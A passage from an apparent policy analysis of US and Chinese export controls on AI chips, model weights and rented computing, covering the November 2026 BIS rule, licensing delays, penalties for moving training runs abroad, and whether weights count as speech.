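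The developer's choice of data centre would matter as much as the size of its model. The ministry proposes automatic licensing for technology that Chinese companies export to computing centres they build and run themselves abroad, which seems to cover an unfinished model sent to such a centre. A developer that rented machines from a Malaysian company might need an ordinary licence, with 45 working days of official review. The spokesperson also promised easier treatment for some exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, so the destination could matter too.

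### The US rule of 19 November

The US government addressed the same business through its rules on chips. In its interim final rule, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted ECCN 4E091, without putting a new control on weights in its place. Because the rule is an interim final rule, it took effect at once, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

The main new provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, covers advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers these chips needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will review applications case by case.

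The US rule is a large change from the guidance of May 2025, which required a licence only for known military-intelligence or weapons uses. The requirement now depends on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing, whatever the model is for. The rule also covers computing used to run finished models, so it would affect a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia to answer requests from customers abroad. China's draft list would not restrict that use.

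Under the BIS rule, a Chinese customer still receives no export when it logs in remotely, but the data centre may need a licence to get its chips or change how it uses them. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its long-standing position on renting out computing power without abandoning it.

The new control seems not to cover chips installed in the United States. A chip that an American cloud company installs in Texas has not been exported, and BIS uses "in-country transfer" only for transfers within a foreign country. On a plain reading, a Chinese company could therefore still rent a large cluster in Texas, subject to the older controls on military uses and listed organisations.

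### Twelve million units in chips

BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, an engineer multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, and takes the highest result. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The same calculation with Nvidia's published speeds for newer chips gives these approximate figures:

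| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 335 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

These are small clusters. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier for an H100, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But they could repeat the main training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of late 2024, in about five months, since DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on chips of similar speed. The threshold therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing for modest models and experiments, but far too little for a new frontier model.

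The threshold is also about a ninth of the 10-megawatt size at which BIS had asked suppliers for extra checks in May 2025. Because BIS set the threshold in units of performance, a Chinese company will be able to rent fewer chips without a licence with each new generation of chips.

An operator cannot avoid the control by dividing chips between "linked" data centres, because BIS adds them together. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Singapore and another 500 in Malaysia, and runs the two sites as one system, the total is about 15.8 million units and the operator needs a licence. If the sites are separate, each is well below the threshold. But a developer would struggle to train one model across both sites without connecting them, and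 the connection might make them linked.

BIS also covered data centres that change customers. For example, an operator that bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies more than the threshold amount of computing. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply, so American chips remain controlled even when built into a foreign server.

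### Recommenders and the 90-day deadline

BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because it did not consider them the same threat to national security. China has restricted exports of recommendation technology since 2020. ByteDance could rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia to train TikTok's recommendation system without triggering the new US control on data centres, but on a plain reading it would need a Chinese licence to send a new version of the algorithm there. If it rented the chips to train a large language model below the Chinese draft's thresholds, it would trigger the US control but, on the same reading, would not need a Chinese licence to send the model there.

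The exclusion may be hard to enforce. A company can train a recommender and a language model on the same machines, and an operator that rents out whole servers may not see which one the customer is training. Operators will probably want written assurance from customers, and perhaps records of how they use the chips.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". At BIS's average processing speed in fiscal 2025, an operator that files after mid-December clearly risks missing the deadline, especially if many others file at the same time.

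A Chinese developer with a training run in progress may be unable to speed up the licensing, because the data centre or whoever else transfers the chips must get the licence. The developer could save checkpoints frequently and look for another site. Moving the run to China might mean rewriting the training code for Chinese chips, and moving it to a second foreign data centre would raise the same licensing problem.

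### Five countries and an exclusion for Americans

BIS also began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. It considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list, and BIS threatened consequences such as import restrictions for countries that tolerate evasion.

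The requirement does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American developer can therefore equip a training site in Malaysia without a licence, while a French or Malaysian company would need one. Now that 4E091 has been deleted, the American developer also normally needs no licence to send its closed weights there. For the developer with a half-finished run of 2 × 10^26 operations, Malaysia is now an easier destination than the United Arab Emirates, where even an American company needs a licence for chips.

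The exclusion applies only to the new requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company in Malaysia can bring in chips for its own data centre, but the data-centre control applies if the company then rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer.

Chinese companies already needed a licence for chips at any site of their own, in Southeast Asia or elsewhere, because of where they have their headquarters. Renting was the main lawful way around this, and Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose of the rule as keeping companies from using remote computing to circumvent existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.)

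### Chinese companies training in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers had been renting chips in the region for some time. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and planned to train a model there and bring it back to China.

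If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, the company was renting 2,400 chips, or about 38 million units of TPP. The data centre would now need a licence, because that is three times the new threshold. The Chinese draft would probably not affect the company. In three months, 2,400 H100s can perform about 7 × 10^24 operations, far below the draft's limit, and the finished weights were going into China. The draft also does not list hard drives full of training data, though China's separate laws on data exports might apply to them.

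In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought. At the B200's rating, the chips come to about 83 million units, nearly seven times the threshold. Indosat would need a licence to keep serving INF Tech after the 90 days. Because Indonesia is one of the five countries, Indosat's suppliers would now also need a licence to send it more chips.

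The largest developers are likely to fall under both governments' rules. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, usually leased from non-Chinese owners. A training run for a leading model would far exceed the US threshold. If the model met one of the tests in China's draft, the company would also need Beijing's permission to send an unfinished version abroad. The report described DeepSeek as an exception that trained in China. If so, neither government's rule on foreign sites would affect its training.

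| Developer and plan | New US rule | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| American company, own site in Malaysia | No chip licence, but reporting | Does not apply |
| French company, own site in Malaysia | Chip licence | Does not apply |
| Chinese company renting 500 H100s in Malaysia | Below the data-centre threshold; new chips for a Malaysian operator need a licence | Licence only for listed technology |
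| Chinese company renting 20,000 H100s in Malaysia | Data centre needs a licence | Probably an ordinary licence for a listed model |
| Chinese company, own site in Malaysia | Chip licence, as before | Automatic licensing for listed technology |

For a large Chinese developer, the two sets of rules work against each other. Beijing would make it easiest to send a model to a data centre the company owns, where it can keep control of the technology, but Washington has long restricted chips for those sites. The company could use Chinese chips there. However, under BIS's 2025 guidance, using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world may violate US export rules. The company might accept that risk if it did little business with the United States.

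A developer could also start a new model abroad. If it hired engineers in Singapore and wrote the code there, it would export little or nothing from China, and the draft list would hardly affect it. It would still need the chips. The US rule depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, so foreign staff and a foreign subsidiary would not exempt it.

### Early reactions

Comment in China's state media was favourable. Cui Fan, the trade professor whom Xinhua had quoted on ByteDance in 2020, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue would help keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicted that companies would face more clearly defined restrictions when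 they expand overseas. The parameter and operation counts are clearly defined, and a company can check them itself, but the ranking and "important data" are less clearly defined.

Rong, who broadly supports the draft, says it sets a rather low bar for chip designs, since the entries extend to designs for 14-nanometre manufacturing, a process that leading chipmakers introduced more than a decade ago. The article also expects the draft to make technology transfer harder across the world's AI industry. The ministry responds to such concerns that most AI technology would remain free to export and that it will remove outdated items from the list.

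The US rule met more open resistance. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened on 17 November to retaliate if the US acted alone on remote access. A month earlier, PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) had described progress between the two governments on AI safety talks and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents.

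Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements on the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Operators had relied for years on BIS's advisory opinions when they rented chips to foreigners, so they have a reasonable complaint if officials now treat those contracts as suspect. The firm also suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method for adding linked sites together.

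In its press release, BIS describes the rule's text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations, and the wording may reflect a disagreement inside the administration, though BIS did not explain it. Any such disagreement could matter to applicants, because BIS will run the case-by-case reviews that decide how strict the rule is in practice.

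## Delay and criminal liability for a move today

In December 2026, an American developer can move a half-finished training run to Britain without a licence, but may wait months for permission to install chips in the Gulf. A Chinese developer moving to Malaysia does not yet need a Chinese licence, but the data centre it rents from there needs an American licence. A new order could change any of these requirements within a day, and anyone who knowingly moved without the newly required permission would risk prison.

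### What needs a licence

Suppose each developer has completed 45 per cent of a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps its weights closed. The American company is moving to its own site in Britain or the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese company is renting 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a Malaysian operator. None of them has military customers or links to an organisation on the Entity List.

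| | US developer to Britain | US developer to the UAE | Chinese developer to Malaysia | What a new order could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | No licence | No licence | No licence; registration in some cases | A US licence for every destination; a Chinese licence once the draft list takes effect |
| Training code | Normally no licence | Normally no licence | Normally no licence; registration for some cluster software | The same |
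| Training data | Mostly outside the rules | Mostly outside the rules | China's data-export laws may apply | Little on the US side |
| Know-how | Normally no licence | Normally no licence | No licence for unlisted methods, but some staff need approval to travel | A US licence to brief foreign staff; a Chinese exit ban |
| Chips | No licence | Licence | The data centre needs a US licence | A licence for Britain too, or conditions on training |

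Chips account for most of the difference, because an American company needs a licence to send them to the UAE but not to Britain. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it helped negotiate agreements that let the UAE and Saudi Arabia invest in advanced American chips "under strong security conditions". A developer may therefore be able to get a licence for the Gulf, but it will probably come with conditions.

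Those conditions could create legal problems for a company that changes its plans. *Penalties*, the ECRA section on offences in the U.S. Code, requires anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a licence to report a material change in the facts or in their intentions. If the developer got chips into the UAE by saying it would use them to answer users' queries, it would have to notify the department before moving a training run onto them.

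A new US letter could cover weights, code and unpublished methods together, because all three are normally subject to the EAR.

The administration may also have another instrument, an unpublished federal framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes as a de facto licensing system for models. Outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government. A developer that has agreed to its terms would want to check them before sending anything to Britain.

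### How long BIS takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must decide a licence application, or refer it to the president, within 90 calendar days of registering it, according to its *Procedures for processing license applications*. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a think-tank survey of technology exporters, describes the stages. BIS has nine days for an initial review, and other agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to one interagency committee and possibly to a second. A few periods don't count towards the 90 days, such as the time an applicant takes to answer a question.

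BIS points out that its 62-day average for 2025 was well within the limit and close to the 60 days of 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown.

Exporters report much slower reviews. In the CSIS survey, conducted from January to March 2026, 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days and a third reported more than 300. Only 22 per cent reported averages within the legal limit. The median was 210 days for companies that named China as a primary market and 135 days for the others, though the 135-day figure comes from only seven companies.

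A July survey by the US-China Business Council found a similar backlog, according to *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026). Two-thirds of companies had applications pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had some pending for one to two years. Most said comparable licences had taken one to three months under the previous administration.

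Both surveys rest on only 31 companies, reached through business groups with an interest in faster licensing. CSIS warns that exporters with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond. But the official average and the surveys can both be right. BIS averages only the applications it has processed, so one that has sat untouched for 18 months doesn't affect the figure until BIS decides it. The average also includes many routine goods, whereas two-thirds of the CSIS respondents were in the semiconductor industry.

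Staffing probably explains part of the delay. A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) puts the Commerce Department's staff losses at roughly 20 per cent and cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. But some of the delay looks deliberate. Several exporters told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final stage while BIS's leaders decided on policy. An application to export the weights of a frontier model, for which BIS has almost no precedent, could easily stall at the same point.

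Export licences can be slow even for allies. Chip licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Deemed exports may be slower still. Exporters in the CSIS survey singled them out for especially long delays, and 35 per cent of Zheng's respondents complained about them. If a new order covered foreign staff, a developer might receive permission to send its checkpoint to Britain while still waiting for permission to show it to its own foreign engineers.

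In April 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would direct BIS to decide license applications within 90 days and order an audit of its reviews (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*). Since the regulations already set a 90-day limit, the audit might do more good than the deadline.

### The delay in weeks

The estimates below cover the time from the decision to move until training resumes abroad. They assume that the site has power and, unless the law bars them, suitable chips. They also assume that copying the checkpoint takes a night and that the developer needs two weeks for legal checks and a test of the resumed run. They exclude construction, which can take longer than getting any licence.

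The official average wait for a US licence is nine weeks, and the average for chips going to allies is 11. The CSIS median is 19 weeks for exporters without much business in China and 30 for those with it. No figures have been published for model weights, so these are stand-ins, and the true wait could fall outside this range.

| Move | No new order | With a new order |
|---|---|---|
| US developer to Britain | 2 weeks | 9 to 19 weeks |
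| US developer to the UAE, using chips already there under a suitable licence | 2 weeks | 9 to 30 weeks |
| US developer to the UAE, bringing new chips | 11 to 30 weeks, plus delivery | 11 to 30 weeks, plus delivery |
| Chinese developer to rented chips in Malaysia | 30 weeks or more | 30 weeks or more |

For a move to Britain, the developer's lawyers would confirm that no control-list entry describes the files, screen the British site and its staff, and let the upload start. If the developer had received a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, it would have to apply for a licence. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating, but it was asking to serve customers again. A government that had just ordered a model to stay in the country would have less reason to hurry, and it could refuse.

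How much the wait harms the developer depends on why it is leaving. If the order restricts only exports, training can continue at home, perhaps without some of the foreign staff. If the developer's own government has halted the run, the chips sit idle until the licence arrives.

**The Gulf.** A new order adds no time in the third row because BIS could review the weights and the chips together. But it would let BIS block the run even if it approves the chips, which are no use for this run without the checkpoint.

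**Malaysia.** Twenty thousand H100s have a total processing performance of about 316 million units, 26 times the threshold above which a data centre serving a Chinese company needs a US licence. It is unclear whether the grace period for existing operators, which ends on 17 February 2027, would cover a new customer. Even if it did, the 74 days from 5 December would allow only about 5 × 10^25 operations, less than half of those remaining.

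China's draft list might not lengthen the delay. Once the list is law, the two official stages of a Chinese application would take up to nine weeks, and the application could run alongside the American one. But if Beijing refused the application or banned the engineers from leaving, the delay would have no fixed end.

A developer that can't get permission to export its checkpoint can start again abroad. At the throughput assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s could repeat the first 45 per cent of the run in about 52 days, and 20,000 could do it in about 130. With the larger cluster, starting over in Britain would take less time than getting a licence takes on average. But the developer can start over there only if the code and the people who understand it are already in Britain, or if the order leaves them free to go. It would also pay for nearly half the run twice.

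### Civil fines and crimes

ECRA treats mistakes differently from crimes. To impose a civil penalty, BIS generally has to show only that someone broke the rules, whatever they knew. The maximum fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. After offering a hearing, BIS can also revoke licences and bar the violator from exporting.

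An export violation is a crime only if the person acted "willfully". Courts usually require that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, as in the Roth case, but the defendant need not have known which rule prohibited it. A convicted individual faces up to 20 years in prison, and an individual or a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

Suppose a laboratory's servers copy every new checkpoint to Britain at midnight. A letter arrives on Friday evening, but nobody tells the engineer who looks after the servers. That night's copy is a violation for which BIS could fine the company, but the engineer has committed no crime. If a manager reads the letter, remembers the midnight copy and decides to let the copying continue until Monday, prosecutors have a criminal case against the manager and probably the company. Each further copy could count as a separate violation.

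A laboratory that discovers an accidental copy should probably report it. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* describes recent settlements in which companies received meaningful credit for voluntary disclosure, even in cases involving chips and China.

The statute doesn't explain how to calculate "twice the value of the transaction" when a company sends a file to itself. If BIS used the cost of training, a checkpoint that had cost $200 million would expose the developer to a $400 million fine. The developer would object that the transaction had no such value because it sold nothing. Either way, the US formula gives BIS a firmer basis for a fine than China's multiple of illegal gains would.

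The U.S. Code covers anyone who causes, aids, permits or approves a violation, so the engineer who types the command and the director who signed off on the move could both be charged. It also covers anyone who stores, transports, finances or services an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. That would include a cloud company that hosted the checkpoint and had seen the letter, or a bank that knowingly paid for the transfer. Prosecutors would still have to prove that each defendant acted wilfully.

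The same provision could apply to the Chinese developer in Malaysia. It covers anyone who "uses" an item subject to the EAR while knowing of a violation. If the developer knew that its Malaysian operator had no licence for the chips, it could itself be breaking US law. Its engineers would have little to fear, though, unless they travelled to a country that would hand them over to the US.

After a conviction, a court can order forfeiture of the exported technology, the proceeds and any property used to commit the offence. For an AI company, that might mean the weights and the servers that sent them. The forfeiture clause refers to controls under ECRA's general licensing section, so a defendant might argue that it doesn't apply to an order based only on the separate section on emerging technology. That section was one of the two grounds for the June letter.

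Most violations end far below these maximums. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 53 administrative cases with civil penalties of about $108 million. Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of that, and the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. BIS also sent 455 warning letters. Its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions and 2,668 months of imprisonment, but those convicted include drug and gun smugglers, so the average sentence is a poor guide to what an AI engineer would face.

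However, civil and criminal penalties totaled about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, has called the maximum fines insufficient, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that legislation pending in September would raise those maximums.

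### Before and after the letter

No rule prohibits a company from leaving before an order. Closed weights are no longer on the control list, and ordinary commercial training in Britain triggers none of the controls on end uses. The US Constitution also forbids Congress to punish people for something that was legal when they did it. Once BIS has sent a letter, the same upload needs a licence and the company knows it, so uploading anyway would be strong evidence of wilfulness.

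Liability is less clear in the hours just before a letter arrives. In June, officials asked Anthropic to pause its release before they sent anything binding. Suppose they phoned a developer and asked it to keep its weights in the country, and the developer uploaded them to Britain that evening. On a plain reading, ignoring the request would not have broken any rule. But if the officials had said that Chinese military intelligence had people inside the British site, the developer would have had "knowledge" of a forbidden end use, and the upload would have needed a licence even without a letter.

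Lying to the officials on that call would be a separate offence. ECRA prohibits false or misleading statements to any federal agency in connection with an export of an item subject to the EAR, even when the export needs no licence. A developer may decline to discuss its plans, but it can't say the weights are staying in Texas while it copies them to Britain.

ECRA also prohibits acting "with intent to evade" the regulations or an order. Prosecutors might bring this charge against a company that rushed its weights abroad because it expected a letter the next day. The charge looks weak, since there was not yet an order to evade. It would be much stronger if the company knew the letter was coming and told staff not to open their email.

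Timing also affects what anyone can do with the copy afterwards. If the developer exported its checkpoint after the letter, anyone who knows this and stores or uses the file commits a new violation. A British data centre, a lender or a later buyer would have good reason to refuse to deal with it.

BIS can choose to ease the transition to new controls. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule, unlike the June letter, gave some shipments already in transit 30 days' protection.

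### People and assets already abroad

Recent cases involving exports of software and data have ended in a large penalty and a prison sentence. BIS imposed the $95 million penalty on Cadence for exporting chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organisations on the Entity List that it linked to China's nuclear weapons programme. Yuksel Senbol went to prison for a fraud in which she let someone in Turkey view restricted drawings remotely. Neither case involved model weights, and in both, the recipients or the data were already under specific controls, which isn't true of a closed model sent to the developer's own site in Britain.

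The Applied Materials settlement of February 2026 concerned chip-making equipment, but it may also matter to a developer that finishes its training abroad. The company and its Korean subsidiary shipped the equipment from South Korea to a listed Chinese company. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, BIS concluded that the work done in South Korea had not turned the American equipment into a foreign product, so US reexport rules still applied. The companies paid about $252.5 million, twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allows.

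A developer might similarly argue that a model trained to 45 per cent in Texas and finished in Britain has become British. BIS could cite the Applied Materials case in reply. The comparison isn't perfect, because further training can change every weight in the file, and a settlement doesn't bind a court. Still, a company would be taking a large risk if it sold the finished model in a third country on the assumption that US jurisdiction had ended. The argument that a model is outside US jurisdiction is much stronger if it was trained from scratch in Britain. BIS's 2025 rule on weights made abroad with American chips applied only to 4E091 weights and lapsed with that entry.

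US enforcement also covers transfers within a foreign country. BIS fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to listed organisations. Prosecutors have charged senior people as well. In March 2026 they accused three men, including a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

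Arresting someone abroad is harder. The United States has extradition treaties with Britain and Malaysia but not with the UAE or China. A British court would normally also ask whether the conduct is a crime in Britain, and disobeying a secret American letter about a file might not be one. An American engineer who moved to Abu Dhabi could be fairly safe there but would risk arrest on a visit home.

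The company's hardware is more exposed than its staff. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without a hearing, for up to 180 days, and renew it. The order bars the company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and bars anyone else from taking part in an export transaction with it. Chips fail constantly in a large training run. If a developer in Britain could no longer buy spare parts for its American chips, its cluster would probably shrink week by week, even if the British authorities took no action.

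BIS first has to find out about a transfer, which is difficult when the export is a file. It carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after shipment. An inspector can count the servers in a Kuala Lumpur data center but can't easily tell whether one of them holds an extra copy of a checkpoint.

### Whether this adds up to a strong barrier

The best evidence that the barrier is strong is that Anthropic obeyed within hours an order it considered a mistake. A large American developer has employees with families in the country, shareholders who can sue, and customers who would leave a company under indictment. Its directors are also less likely to risk 20 years in prison than a fine.

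Before any order, a developer could spend a year building up a British subsidiary with its own staff, customers and bank accounts, and send each checkpoint there as a routine backup. If an order then came, the US government would have less to threaten. But officials would have had a year to notice, and the parent company would still be in the United States.

Export controls are harder to evade for a training run than for a model file. People who consider the barrier weak usually start with the ease of copying, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe frontier models as hard to control with conventional legal mechanisms such as export controls. That is plainly right about the file, but a checkpoint is of little use without tens of thousands of chips, which are easy to locate and depend on American suppliers. The Chinese developer in Malaysia can copy the checkpoint overnight, but the chips take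 at least 30 weeks.

A developer can also repeat the run abroad, as the 52-day estimate suggests. This is a serious weakness that better control of the checkpoint wouldn't fix. BIS could cover code and unpublished methods in the same letter, but it can't easily stop Americans from moving to London to work on an ordinary commercial model, because the existing controls on US persons concern uses such as weapons and military intelligence. The practical limit is how many experienced people would go.

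Publishing the weights takes them outside the regulations. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The commercial cost of publishing deters a developer with a half-finished run more than the law does, though a company that already planned an open release would lose much less.

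The exemption for allies is the easiest gap for Washington to close. Britain needs no licence today because BIS chose not to require one, and the June letter covered British recipients like any others. But to close the gap, BIS would have to review transfers it has no reason to distrust, with a depleted staff and a backlog of more important applications.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment's protection of speech could limit what BIS puts in a new licensing rule. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them. This is sensible even if one doubts that weights are speech, because a court that disagreed might strike down a system without such protections and leave BIS with no control at all.

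Rozenshtein (2024) takes the contrary view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. On that view, BIS could license weights much as it licenses machine tools. He has a point about how the files are used, since people don't read through 2.8 trillion numbers to learn what their author thinks.

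Others focus on what a model produces. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because they model expressive activity. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that its rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, replies that a chatbot's opinion on the best Beatle isn't a message from one human to another, but accepts that a law on weights could in some cases be unconstitutional.

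In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider the parts of a model separately, which is useful for analyzing a training run. They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They also think that restricting open release would be a prior restraint, as in Bernstein's case, and that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic example of one. By this reasoning, a developer has its weakest speech claim for the checkpoint and a better one for readable training code, which resembles the programs in the encryption cases. An engineer who explains a method to a colleague in London is engaging in speech in the ordinary sense.

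The Supreme Court set out safeguards against prior restraint in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Officials had to decide quickly, and if they wanted to stop a film, they had to go to court themselves and prove their case. BIS's 90-day limit is long by that standard, and BIS often misses it. Its letters can rest on secret evidence, and ECRA exempts its decisions from much of the usual court review. A licensing rule on the Freedman model would need published criteria and probably a deadline of a few weeks. The developer going to Britain could then wait perhaps four weeks after an order, instead of nine to 19.

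The developer might not benefit, though, because it isn't publishing anything. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. But a judge could strike down a licence requirement for publishing weights and still uphold one for moving a closed checkpoint.

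A good claim might also succeed too late to help. A judge can suspend an order within days, but judges are reluctant to do so when officials cite national security, and Bernstein waited four years for the appeals court to rule. The rest of this run would take about 23 weeks on 20,000 H100s.
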